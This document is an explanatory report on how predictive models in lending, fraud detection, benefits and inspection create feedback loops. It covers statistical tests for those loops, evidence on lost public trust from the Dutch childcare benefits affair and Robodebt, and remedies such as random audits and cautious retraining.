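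To show that the model caused a change, the tester can alter its predictions deliberately and see whether the data respond. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, do this with a checkerboard test:

1. Divide a feature, such as income, into bands. Give everyone in a band the same prediction, whatever the real model would predict.
2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the predictions, so that bands marked "repay" become "default" and the reverse. Keep swapping at regular intervals.
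3. Within each interval, measure whether each kind of case became more or less common.
4. Compare the changes under correct predictions with the changes under incorrect ones.

If predicting that a band of applicants will repay draws in more applicants of the same kind, the band should grow while it has that prediction and stop growing after the swap. A recession probably wouldn't explain this pattern, because it is unlikely to start and stop in time with the swaps.

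In simulations, the test usually detected loops that were strong enough or had enough time to develop. It also worked despite outside drift, unless sudden changes came more often than the swaps. When there was no loop, it still reported one in up to 20% of runs, even though the researchers had set the significance level at 1%. It detected almost all the artificial loops they added to a set of loan applications, except the weakest. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, so it may be of little use to fraud teams.

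Falling error rates don't rule out a feedback loop, because a loop can make cases easier to predict. In the same simulations, a standard monitor that raises an alarm when a model's errors increase missed the loop in every setting. Another monitor, which tracks the features, detected the change when the deployed model was driving it, but it can't distinguish a loop from drift with an outside cause.

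To run a checkerboard test, a lender would have to spend part of the time deliberately refusing people it expects to repay and lending to people it expects to default. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unethical or impractical. The test also works best before the real model makes most decisions, because a loop that has already settled no longer changes the data.

### Testing predictions at random before deployment

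A simpler test, published in July 2026, asks only whether predictions change outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign each person one of two predictions by lot, act on it and compare the outcomes. An institution can do this while it is still collecting training data. The researchers estimate the minimum number of people needed for each prediction as:

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

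Here p and q are the shares of people with the outcome under each prediction, and 3.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level. In the earlier example, where 10% of borrowers default at a standard interest rate and 14% at a higher one, the formula gives about 510 borrowers for each prediction. If the rates are 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. These are low estimates, because a sample of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling the sample size raises the chance of detection to about 80%.

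Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the method detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that for some systems the necessary experiment may be too large to carry out, and that late or unreliable labels can produce wrong results.

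In lending, the test suits interest rates and credit limits better than refusals, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The Mexican experiment with randomly assigned card rates had essentially this design. The test can wrongly show no effect if a decision helps some people and harms others equally. An effect on everyone also doesn't necessarily change the gap between groups, so a test for bias has to compare the size of the effect in each group. If higher rates raise default by one percentage point in one group and four in another, retraining on those defaults could widen the gap in predicted risk.

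### Allowing for errors that retraining carries forward

Even without outside drift, measurements from successive rounds are not independent. A chance error in one model changes the data for the next, which then inherits part of the error. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, published in November, work out how to include this in confidence intervals. For a model with one parameter, their result is:

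variance in the next round = g² × variance in this round + variance from new sampling

The factor g measures how much a small change in the current model alters the next one. It resembles the gain but applies to the model's parameter instead of the gap between groups. If g is 0.57, about a third of the variance carries over from each round to the next, and the correct confidence interval is eventually about a fifth wider than one that treats each round separately.

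Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market where high interest rates drive safer borrowers away. They tried to estimate the stable model that retraining would eventually settle on. Each method was meant to produce intervals that contain that model 95% of the time.

| How the interval was calculated | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| From the first round of retraining only | 82% | 4% |
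| After repeated retraining, ignoring inherited error | 95% | 92% |
| After repeated retraining, including inherited error | 95% | 97% |

The first method did badly mainly because the first retrained model was still far from the stable one. One round of retraining can therefore be a poor guide to a loop's final effect, however large the sample. Correcting for inherited error made almost no difference when feedback was weak, so a tester needs to know how strong the feedback is before deciding whether to ignore that error.

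Estimating g requires new labels in every round. It also requires small deliberate changes to the policy, unless the institution already knows how the model affects the data. A lender might use slightly different settings for some borrowers and compare the resulting data. This is easier to justify than assigning predictions at random, but small changes have small effects, which may take large samples to detect. The theory also assumes that only the model changes the population. If the economy is changing too, the lender should run the different policies at the same time so that outside events affect them all.

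### When retraining widens a gap and when it narrows it

General studies of retraining disagree about whether it increases or reduces bias. Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, used real data to simulate decisions with selective labels, such as loan approvals. They found that continuously updating the model could reduce discrimination over time and make decisions more profitable overall. A plausible reason is that when a model undervalues a group but still accepts some of its members, their repayments raise the next model's estimate for the group.

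People who can override the model could prevent this improvement, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory. If an officer keeps refusing members of a group whom the model would accept, the bank never sees the repayments that would have corrected its error. Laws that require human involvement therefore don't guarantee fairer results.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when a model's outputs become labels. Suppose a model can't tell apart the health workers in a set of photographs, two-thirds of which are labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor". If the model always gives the most likely answer, it labels every new photograph "nurse", and the next dataset contains a larger share of "nurse" labels. If it answers "nurse" only two-thirds of the time, it preserves the original proportions.

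They prove a limit on the growth of bias:

total growth ≤ bias added by one round of training / share of new labels that come from people

If training adds at most two points of bias and people supply half of the new labels, the total bias can't exceed four points. If people supply a fifth, the limit is ten. The formula is b / (1 − k), as in the gain model, where b is the most bias training can add and k is the share of new labels that come from the model. The proof assumes that the model doesn't affect which cases arrive and that the limit on the bias added by training doesn't rise as the dataset grows.

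In two image experiments, bias grew less when the model started out closely matching the proportions in its data. In the first, half the images were of dogs, and the model reproduced that share closely. After 90 rounds of retraining, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.3 points when people supplied half the new labels, and by 0.8 when they supplied a fifth. The second used images of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people in the dataset were women. The first model already answered "woman" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds this had risen to between 95% and 97%. In the dog experiment, accuracy improved while the bias grew, so a rising accuracy score doesn't rule out amplification.

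| Study | Setting | Data | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | Loan-like decisions with repeated updating | Simulation based on real data | Discrimination can fall, but human overrides can prevent or reverse this |
| Taori and Hashimoto, dogs | Image labels reused for training | Computer-generated images, simulated rounds | Bias grows slightly |
| Taori and Hashimoto, gender | Image labels reused for training | Real images, simulated rounds | Bias grows until almost every answer is "woman" |
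| Mishler and Dalmasso | Loans and home ownership | Simulated | A gap opens in use, without retraining |
| Wyllie and colleagues | Chains of image classifiers | Images generated from real datasets | The gap usually grows, more slowly if half the data is original |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Lending with hidden outcomes | Simulation based on credit scores | The gap stays large if the lender measures it only among accepted applicants |

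None of these studies followed a deployed system, and they measure different things, so the table can't show how often gaps grow in practice. It does suggest what to look for.

The first condition is where the labels come from. Bauer and colleagues' simulated bank learned from actual outcomes, such as repayments. In the chains of classifiers, each model's mistakes became training labels for the next. A lender that trains on repayments is closer to the simulated bank, while a fraud team that records every blocked application as fraud is closer to the chains.

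Real outcomes help only if the lender accepts at least some members of the group that its model misjudges. Storing decisions as labels also discards the model's uncertainty. Approvals and fraud flags usually depend on a fixed threshold, so a case with a 60% probability of fraud is recorded simply as fraud.

Human overrides can widen or narrow the gap, depending on whom they favour. SAFE's *Algorithmic Discrimination*, the project page for Bauer and colleagues' research, recommends safeguards to stop human decision-makers from continuing discriminatory patterns. Testers need a record of both the model's recommendation and the final decision in every case to tell whether a growing gap comes from the model or from the people who overrule it.

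## How to test whether trust is falling

Staff who overrule a model more often may be correcting its mistakes, or they may have stopped trusting it. A tester should measure trust separately among staff, the people the model assesses and the wider public. Surveys can cover all three groups, but how the groups behave matters more for a feedback loop because their behaviour changes the data.

| Whose trust | Behaviour that can reveal a loss | Other possible causes |
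|---|---|---|
| People the model judges | They stop applying, claiming or using their accounts | They no longer need the service, or a rival is cheaper |
| Staff who use the model | They overrule the score or ignore it | The model has become less accurate, or the score adds nothing to the file |
| The public | More complaints and appeals, worse survey answers, less compliance | Other news, or a simpler complaints form |

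An institution can test whether its staff rely on the score by showing it to them in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest. If they refuse 30% of high-risk applications when they see the score and 29% when they don't, the score has almost no influence on their decisions. In the Senegalese tax experiment, audits selected by the risk score were less likely to take place than those the inspectors chose. Distrust may explain this, but so may practical obstacles to auditing those firms.

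Appeals are harder to interpret because a drop in them can mean more trust or less. People who appeal still expect a fair hearing, but those who have given up on the institution may pay a debt they don't owe without contesting it.

### How withdrawal changes the data

Lost trust can create its own feedback loop. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benefit claimants are fraudulent. After a wave of false accusations, 200 honest claimants stop claiming, while the fraudsters stay. The fraud rate rises from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody cheats more than before. A retrained model then rates the group as riskier, the agency checks it more often, and more of the honest claimants leave.

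Withdrawal can also raise the trust scores in a survey. If 800 claimants rate their trust in an agency at 7 out of 10 and 200 wrongly accused claimants rate it at 3, the average is 6.2. If half of the accused then stop claiming and the agency surveys only current claimants, the average rises to 6.6 without anyone changing their mind. A tester therefore needs to keep surveying people after they leave and to look for eligible people who never apply, like discouraged borrowers in lending.

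### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Its risk model was only one part of what went wrong. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that a government that does not see people loses trust, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

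The share of Dutch people who gave the government a pass mark fell from two-thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021). People who had lost confidence often cited the affair, but also the stalled talks on a new cabinet. The pandemic is another possible cause. Van der Heijden and Oberman, in *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*, found that the share of people who trusted the government fell from 69% to 29% in the year and a half after the pandemic began.

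Claimants' views are more closely connected to the affair. Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays these benefits, has them grade its work from 1 to 10 each year. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) gives these results:

| Year | Average grade from claimants | Share giving 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.64 | 17% |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 31% |
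| 2023 | 6.05 | 29% |
| 2024 | 6.74 | 19% |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 16% |

The timing of the fall fits the affair, although the grade had also dropped to 6.10 in 2015, before the affair became a national scandal. Some of the recovery may come from a change in the question's wording. Until 2023 the question named the agency as part of the tax authority, and in 2024, when the grade jumped, it began using the agency's own name. The survey also appears to leave out people who had stopped claiming.

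The starting year also matters, because a study that begins after trust has fallen can't detect the initial loss. Panteia's *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, found that claimants' trust was stable and slightly above neutral from 2021 to 2024, but the grade had already fallen by 2021.

If the affair had frightened people away from benefits in general, more eligible people should have stopped claiming them. In *Onbenut recht*, Verberk, Hofland and colleagues (2025) used administrative records to estimate the share of eligible people who did not claim. Between 2018 and 2021 it rose from 10% to 12% for rent benefit and from almost 11% to just over 12% for healthcare benefit. For the child budget, an income-related payment to parents, it fell from almost 15% in 2016 to 8.5% in 2021.

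These figures don't show a general decline in claiming. Part of the rise for rent benefit probably came from a 2020 rule change that extended the benefit to households entitled to smaller amounts, which are less likely to claim. But the study left out childcare benefit, where any effect of the affair should be largest, and it did not examine why people didn't claim.

Interviews offer some evidence about those reasons. Wijzer in geldzaken (2022), a Dutch financial education platform, found that fear of having to repay was one of the main reasons for not claiming. People had become afraid after they or someone they knew had a bad experience. Panteia found that some recipients didn't dare to spend the money they received.

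Something other than a fraud model may cause this fear. The agency pays an advance based on estimated income and reclaims any excess later, so an honest claimant whose income rises can face a large bill. *Het ongemak van complexiteit* (2026), a report by the Dutch inspectorate for taxes and benefits (Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane), attributes much of claimants' uncertainty to this system. The interviews make it plausible that bad experiences drive people away, but they don't show how many people the affair itself deterred.

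### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people react to false accusations generated by a computer. It can't show how retraining affects trust, because it used an income-averaging rule and no predictive model. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, its benefits service, with their annual tax records (Braithwaite, 2020, *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*). Centrelink counted income by the fortnight, so the scheme spread the tax figure evenly over the period of work.

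For example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claims benefits while out of work. If the tax record doesn't show when they worked, the rule spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and assigns them A$1,000 for each fortnight in which they truthfully reported no income. The system then sends them a notice of a debt that they have to disprove.

Many people paid debts they didn't believe they owed, because they feared debt collectors or couldn't find old payslips. Others deliberately overestimated their future income to avoid a notice. Braithwaite draws these accounts from a Senate inquiry and press reports, so they don't show how common either reaction was. Both reactions would add errors to the records used to train a model, because false debts would look confirmed and reported incomes would include money people had never earned.

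Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) analysed statements from 877 people who had received notices. Nearly half described significantly raised stress, but the analysis did not measure trust. It also reports that people who received their notices later knew less about how to appeal than those who received them earlier, although the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. If the pattern is real, a low number of appeals could mean that people didn't know how to appeal.

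National surveys can't provide a comparison of trust before and after Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025* (2025) dates the first full survey to March 2019, almost three years after the scheme began. In the 2023 survey, 63% of respondents trusted Centrelink, the lowest share for any of the 17 services, according to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*.

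That ranking doesn't show that Robodebt was responsible. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) reports that 40% of people who were dissatisfied with their lives trusted public services, compared with 75% of those who were satisfied. A service for people in financial trouble may therefore score badly whatever it does. By 2025 Centrelink was one of five agencies where trust, satisfaction or both had risen by more than five points.

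Timing can also suggest the wrong cause. The Canberra Times reported that confidence in the Australian government fell by 10.9 percentage points between October 2019 and January 2020. The government abandoned Robodebt in November 2019, but the newspaper linked the fall to the government's handling of that summer's bushfires.

### After an audit or a blocked payment

Distrust of one agency may affect how people treat another. Braithwaite argues that people harmed by Robodebt might move into undeclared cash work, which would hide their income from the tax office too. She did not measure this, but she cites her 2004 study with Eliza Ahmed, which linked greater tax evasion to the use of the tax system to collect child support and student loans.

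Audits that find nothing wrong are a good way to test whether unnecessary suspicion reduces compliance. The test should measure how much income people report afterwards from sources that only they report, such as cash earnings from self-employment, because employees can't easily hide wages that their employer also reports. Random audits are the best starting point, but people cleared by an audit still differ from unaudited people, because some of the unaudited would have failed. The fairest comparison is with unaudited taxpayers who have similar occupations and reporting histories.

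A drop in reported income after an audit may not mean that taxpayers have lost trust. Someone who hid income and passed the audit has learned that auditors can miss it. Someone else may assume that another audit is unlikely for several years. Asking taxpayers how fair the audit was and how likely they think another one is would help show whether they report less because they resent the audit or because they don't expect to be caught.

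A bank can use its blocking threshold to measure how many customers it loses through false alarms. If it blocks payments that score 0.80 or more, customers whose payments scored 0.79 and 0.81 should be similar. The bank excludes payments that cardholders later report as fraud and tracks the remaining customers for six months. If 6% of the blocked customers and 4% of the others close their accounts or stop using their cards, the block drove away about two in every 100 customers. Counting only closed accounts would miss people who keep the card but switch to using another bank's card. Repeating the comparison for each customer group would show whether false alarms drive some groups away at a higher rate.

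### Correct warnings and hidden fraud

Trust can also fall when a model is right. Fybish and Susnjak discuss hospital models that predict which patients will soon need to be readmitted. If extra care keeps a high-risk patient well, the prediction looks wrong. Retraining on that good outcome can make the model underestimate the risk for the next similar patient, who may not get the same care. Fybish and Susnjak do not measure how much such apparent errors reduce trust.

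Suppose an inspectorate's model flags 100 factories, of which 40 have a fault. The inspectorate announces its visits, 30 of the 40 repair the fault before the visit, and inspectors find only ten faults. The inspectors may conclude that the model is wrong nine times out of ten. Unannounced visits to a random sample of the flagged factories would show that about 40% had faults.

Self-fulfilling predictions make a model look more accurate than it is, so staff may trust it too much. A tester should therefore compare trust with the model's real accuracy rather than assume that rising trust is good.

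A trial of how a fraud model affects trust has to last longer than fraud usually takes to discover. Honest customers notice a blocked payment at once, but missed fraud may not affect trust until somebody discovers it, which may take months. If a bank loosens its model in January, it might block 1,000 fewer honest customers a month and miss 200 more frauds, which victims discover after about three months. A survey in March would probably find happier customers, but the complaints about fraud would start in April.

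In a public programme, an audit or a newspaper may reveal several years of fraud in a single week. Trust could then drop sharply because of errors by a model the agency has already replaced. Testers should record when the errors happened as well as when the public heard about them.

### Whether trust keeps falling

The Dutch and Australian evidence concerns single scandals and doesn't measure trust from one retrained model to the next, so it can't show that feedback reduces trust over time. Dutch claimants' grades fell, stayed low for about three years and then recovered, so even a serious scandal need not start a continuing decline.

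Testing the claim requires measuring the same people's trust repeatedly, including those who leave. *Stable or variable distrust* shows that this is feasible over long periods. It uses 15 waves of a Dutch panel between 2008 and 2023, though it concerns trust in politics. An institution could combine such a panel with a random comparison, as in the test for bias, in which some offices keep the original model and others retrain it on their own decisions. If average trust fell from 6.8 to 6.5 in the offices that kept the original model and from 6.8 to 6.1 in those that retrained it, retraining would account for 0.4 points of the larger decline.

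### Whether explanation or redress restores trust

The Dutch recovery came after the agency changed how it dealt with people. Staff told the inspectorate that they phoned claimants about incomplete applications sooner than in 2019 and gave more thought to how a decision would affect them. The government was also compensating victims of the affair. But Panteia found that many reforms had run at the same time with little data on their effects, so it could not tell which had helped most.

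Among Australians whose trust had risen, the most common explanations were shorter waits, better digital services, clearer communication and more helpful staff, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's 2025 report. These explanations are self-reported and come only from people who had become more trusting. The Essential Report's *Agreement with 'Robodebt' Statements* (2020) found that 74% of Australians wanted the government to apologise to people harmed by the scheme. The government had already announced A$721 million in repayments. The poll doesn't show whether an apology or a refund restores trust in the government.

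Higher take-up doesn't prove that trust has recovered either. The Dutch agency now awards the child budget automatically to parents who already receive child benefit and another of its payments. This can raise take-up even if people are as wary as before, and some parents have phoned to say that they never wanted the money.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. An agency that has wrongly flagged 2,000 people could correct all their records at once and also send a random half of them an explanation of what went wrong. If 70% of that half claim again the following year, compared with 62% of the others, the explanation has brought back eight more people in every 100.

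## How to weaken a harmful loop

An explanation may bring wrongly flagged people back, but the next model will flag them again if it is trained on the same records. To weaken the loop, an institution can change how it obtains labels, records missing ones, retrains the model and lets people challenge or check it.

| Change | What it corrects | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals or audits | Missing outcomes | Bad loans, or fewer violations found | People who never apply, and harm from prices or refusals |
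| Recording blocked and unvisited cases as unknown | False labels | New database fields and less training data | The outcomes are still missing |
| Slower, more cautious retraining | Large swings between models | A later response to new patterns | The model can settle on an inaccurate or unfair answer |
| Appeals, human review and unpredictable checks | Individual mistakes and evasion | Staff time | Mistakes nobody contests, and reviewers' own bias |

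### What unbiased labels cost

A lender already learns how its accepted applicants repay, so it only needs to draw lots among those it would refuse. Suppose it approves 100 of them a month for loans of £500. If 60% default and the lender loses 80% of each defaulted loan, the monthly cost is:

100 × 0.6 × £500 × 0.8 = £24,000

This is before interest. If each of the 40 who repay pays £100 in interest, the cost falls to £20,000.

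One month's loans are enough to estimate the default rate to within about 10 percentage points, and a year's loans to within about 3. Comparing groups takes more data. The next table gives 95% margins of error, assuming two groups of equal size, both with a default rate of 60%.

| What the lender measures | One month's loans | One year's loans |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate of all refused applicants | ±10 points | ±3 points |
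| Default rate of one group | ±14 points | ±4 points |
| Difference between the groups | ±19 points | ±6 points |

The lender also has to wait for these loans to be repaid or to default, so a sample that starts in January may not be usable until the following year.

The margin of error depends on how many loans are in the sample and hardly at all on the lender's size. A year of random approvals costs £288,000 before interest. That is £2.88 per loan for a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year, but £57.60 for one that makes 5,000. Small lenders might therefore share a sample, if their applicants and loans are similar.

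A lender can also save money by drawing more of the sample from applicants who narrowly missed approval. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people a month, of whom 400 are near the threshold and would default 30% of the time, while the other 600 would default 80% of the time. An ordinary lottery for 100 loans would pick about 40 people from the first group and 60 from the second. If the lender instead picks 80 from the first group and 20 from the second, it expects 40 defaults instead of 60, and the cost falls to £16,000. It must then count each borrower in the first group as five people and each in the second as 30. The margin of error rises only slightly, from about 10 points to 11, but the lender learns much less about the applicants it considers riskiest.

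An agency finds fewer violations when it replaces targeted investigations with random audits. If targeted investigations find fraud in 30% of cases and random audits in 5%, switching 100 investigations a year to random audits means finding 25 fewer frauds. With a fraud rate of 5%, 100 random audits can estimate that rate only to within about 4 percentage points. Estimating it to within 1 point would take about 1,800 audits, so a small agency may have to combine several years of results.

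### Whether it is fair to lend or investigate by lot

Random approvals help applicants whom the model misjudged, but in this example 60 of every 100 borrowers default. Under Liu and colleagues' assumption that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, the average credit score in the sample would fall by 60 points. These borrowers bear much of the harm of producing data that benefits the lender and future applicants.

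Smaller loans reduce that harm. Waiving late fees or not reporting defaults to credit bureaus would too, but these terms could change how people repay, and the lender would then be measuring repayment on a different kind of loan. The lender can also tell applicants that they are part of a trial and let them decline, although those who accept may differ from those who don't.

A reasonable compromise is to start by lending to applicants just below the approval threshold, and go lower only if they repay more often than the model predicted. The lender should exclude anyone who clearly cannot afford the loan, even though it will then not learn whether its model misjudges them. It also needs to check that affordability rules permit the loans.

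In account fraud, the person harmed may not be the applicant. If a bank opens accounts for a random sample of applicants it would have blocked, some of those accounts will be in stolen names. The bank could get many of the same labels, at less risk to victims, by checking these applicants' identities more thoroughly before opening any accounts.

Random audits impose a burden on people whom nobody suspects, but they spread it evenly, while a biased model can place it on the same group year after year. The agency can keep the burden small by continuing to pay benefits during the check, telling people that it chose them at random and not treating an unanswered letter as proof of fraud. Such checks can be quick. The median delay for approved UK benefit advances was one day.

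Fybish and Susnjak discuss the hold-out set, in which an institution keeps some people outside the model's influence and retrains on their outcomes. In a hospital, this could mean withholding extra care from patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. That is harder to justify than a short audit, because the hospital would be denying people help it expects to work.

### Recording blocked and unvisited cases as unknown

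The easiest change is to stop recording decisions as if they were outcomes. Institutions should label a blocked application "unknown" until someone confirms fraud, and a factory "unknown" until inspectors visit it. The record should also show how the institution chose the case (by model, tip or lottery), how likely the case was to be chosen, who established the outcome and when.

This removes false labels but doesn't supply the missing ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 account applications, the true fraud rate was 1%, but the bank recorded almost 6% because it counted every block as fraud. If it instead treats the 5,550 blocked cases as unknown and measures fraud only among accepted applications, it gets 0.4%, which is too low.

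The bank can estimate the number of frauds among blocked applicants by checking a random sample of them. If it thoroughly checks 100, it should find about 11 fraudsters. Each applicant checked represents about 55 who were blocked, so the estimate is about 600 frauds. Adding the 400 frauds among accepted applicants gives the correct total of 1,000. The urn correction for policing data uses the same kind of weighting.

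Old records are harder to repair. If a bank has stored confirmed fraud and unconfirmed flags under one code for years, it may have to treat all those labels as doubtful and train its next model on fewer cases.

### When retraining settles

Even with good labels, a model can keep chasing a population that reacts to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if:

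ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is the population's sensitivity, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ (gamma) is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best ones. A high value means that the data clearly favour one model.
- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how much its slope can change when the data or parameters change. A low value means that a small shift in the data has only a small pull on the model.

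People's reactions to a change in the model must be weak compared with how firmly the data point to one answer. When they are, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.6, a distance of 10 shrinks to at most 6, then 3.6, then 2.2. The factor resembles the gain, but it applies to the model's parameters rather than the gap between groups.

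If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. One of their examples can be applied to an inspectorate. Suppose factories repair every fault when the model puts their risk of a violation at 50% or more, and neglect repairs when it puts the risk lower. A model that predicts certain violation leads to perfect compliance, so the next model predicts no violations. The factories then stop their repairs, and the third model predicts certain violation again. Every model is completely wrong, with a squared error of 1. A model that always predicted 50% would have an error of 0.25.

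The inspectorate could reduce these swings by averaging each newly fitted prediction with the previous one. The predictions would eventually alternate between about 33% and 67%, and the error would fall to 0.44. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar remedy, regularisation, which penalises large changes from one model to the next. Both remedies also slow the response to real changes, which is a serious drawback when a new kind of fraud appears.

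The condition is hard to check because an institution rarely knows how sensitive its population is. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that convergence isn't guaranteed if any assumption fails, and many complex models don't have a strongly convex loss. When a model is retrained on finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a sensitivity below half the usual limit, and it ensures only that the model gets close to the stable one.

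The condition on retraining is less strict when outside influences also shape the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that if at least half of the data mixture always comes from causes other than the model, the part that responds to the model can be up to twice as sensitive and still meet the condition. Failing the condition doesn't prove that retraining will go wrong, since the theorem covers the worst case.

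### Why a settled model can be inaccurate or unfair

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model may not have the lowest error. The same mathematics can describe two equally common kinds of borrower. When the lender treats them alike, one kind defaults 60% of the time and the other 40%. Suppose the lender's prices raise a borrower's default risk by 0.3 percentage points for every point the prediction is above 50%, and lower it by the same amount for every point below.

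| Model | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the prices changed | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Lowest possible error | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model predicts both rates correctly. The last model exaggerates the difference between the borrowers and causes more defaults among the riskier ones, yet its average error is lower because its prices make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. A lender that only minimises performative risk would choose that model, so the lowest error is not a safe goal either.

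The errors are small in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models must be close when the population reacts weakly:

distance between the stable and lowest-error models ≤ 2Lε / γ

Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a case changes. When reactions are strong or the loss is less well behaved, the two models can be far apart. Fybish and Susnjak warn that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk. Valdrighi and colleagues' lender had also reached a stable model, and it kept refusing 90% of its good applicants.

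Retraining can also converge on an unfair model, because it minimises the average error over everyone. Suppose 90% of borrowers belong to one group and 10% to another. A model with error rates of 4% and 20% has an average error of 5.6%, so ordinary training would select it over a model with an error of 6% in both groups. Fybish and Susnjak describe two repairs. Distributionally robust optimisation reduces the model's error for the people it serves worst, which here would lower average accuracy by 0.4 points. Algorithmic reparation selects training data that better represents marginalised groups, but it can also make those groups' wrong labels appear more often in the data.

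The starting model also matters, because some systems have several stable models. A bank that starts with a biased model may settle on a different model from a bank that starts with a fair one, even if both retrain in the same way. Before releasing a retrained model, a bank should therefore compare the error in each group on a random sample, and keep using the old model if the gap between groups has grown.

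### When appeals and human review help

A successful appeal helps the person and corrects a label. But if one group appeals more often than another, the corrections can create a gap between them in the data. Suppose a bank wrongly blocks 100 people in each of two groups. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second appeal, and all the appeals succeed. If the bank records the remaining blocks as fraud, the first group has 50 false labels and the second has 90.

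The bank can avoid this by labelling the outcome of any block without an appeal as unknown and contacting a random sample of those people itself. Relying on appeals alone is risky, because many people under Robodebt paid debts that they didn't believe they owed. Appeals also do little to correct a lender's training data. A refused applicant can show that a recorded income was wrong, but the lender won't know whether the person would have repaid unless it makes the loan.

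Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, as Senegal's tax inspectors may have had. DWP shows reviewers some low-risk cases, which lets them catch mistakes that the model would have passed, and hides the scores so that they don't sway the reviewers.

Reviewing the 5,550 blocked applications would take 925 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers cleared 80% of the innocent applicants and wrongly cleared 20% of the fraudsters, they would approve 3,960 innocent people and 120 fraudsters. Bauer and colleagues found that biased overrides can make even a fair model discriminatory, so the benefit depends on reviewers being equally accurate for every group.

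### How many unpredictable checks are enough

For a low-risk firm that cares only about money, the earlier compliance rule implies a minimum chance of a visit:

cost of compliance / fine

If compliance costs $3,000 and the fine is $50,000, a firm saves money by complying only if its chance of a visit each year is more than 6%. For 500 low-risk firms, that means at least 31 random visits a year. If the fine were $10,000, it would take more than 150. An agency that can't make that many visits may do better to ask for higher fines than to spread too few visits across all the firms.

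Zou's air-monitoring study suggests that unpredictable checks help most where firms can change their behaviour for a day. But surprise visits only give firms a reason to comply if inspectors can detect violations and the agency acts on them. The extra visits in India may have achieved so little because these conditions weren't both met.

### Deciding how much scrutiny a system needs

An institution with dozens of models can't run random samples and appeals for all of them. Fybish and Susnjak propose sorting models by two ratings. Strength is how much a model changes the data it later learns from or is tested on. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. Their matrix gives an example for each combination:

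| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Retail stock forecasts | A trading model that exploits a market flaw once |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Risk scores for bail decisions |
| High strength | Computer-controlled game characters | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

Impact here means how much a prediction changes what it predicts, not how important the prediction is. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but its impact on this scale is negligible because it doesn't alter the hurricane.

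The ratings lead to three levels of scrutiny. For models with low strength and low or medium impact, ordinary monitoring for drift is enough. Models with medium or high strength but low impact can retrain automatically. Any model with high impact needs people to govern it, and its owner should avoid automatic retraining that nobody can inspect. As worded, these levels leave out models with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as online shop recommendations and surge pricing. Many payment fraud models might also fall into this gap.

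Fybish and Susnjak admit that placing a system in the matrix is subjective and that others could argue for a neighbouring cell. For example, they give stock forecasts a medium impact because a wrong forecast loses money, although that loss doesn't come from the forecast changing demand. They give credit scoring a high strength because they assume a powerful self-fulfilling effect, but the experiments in South Africa and Mexico found that interest rates had only modest effects on default. Credit scoring would still need the closest scrutiny even if its strength were lower, because its impact is high.

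The matrix is most useful as a first screen. A model's owner and an independent reviewer could rate the model separately and discuss any differences. An experiment that varies the model's decisions can then replace their guess about the loop's strength with a measurement.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to address feedback loops in some AI systems, but as of December 2026 this requirement does not yet apply to credit or benefit models. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

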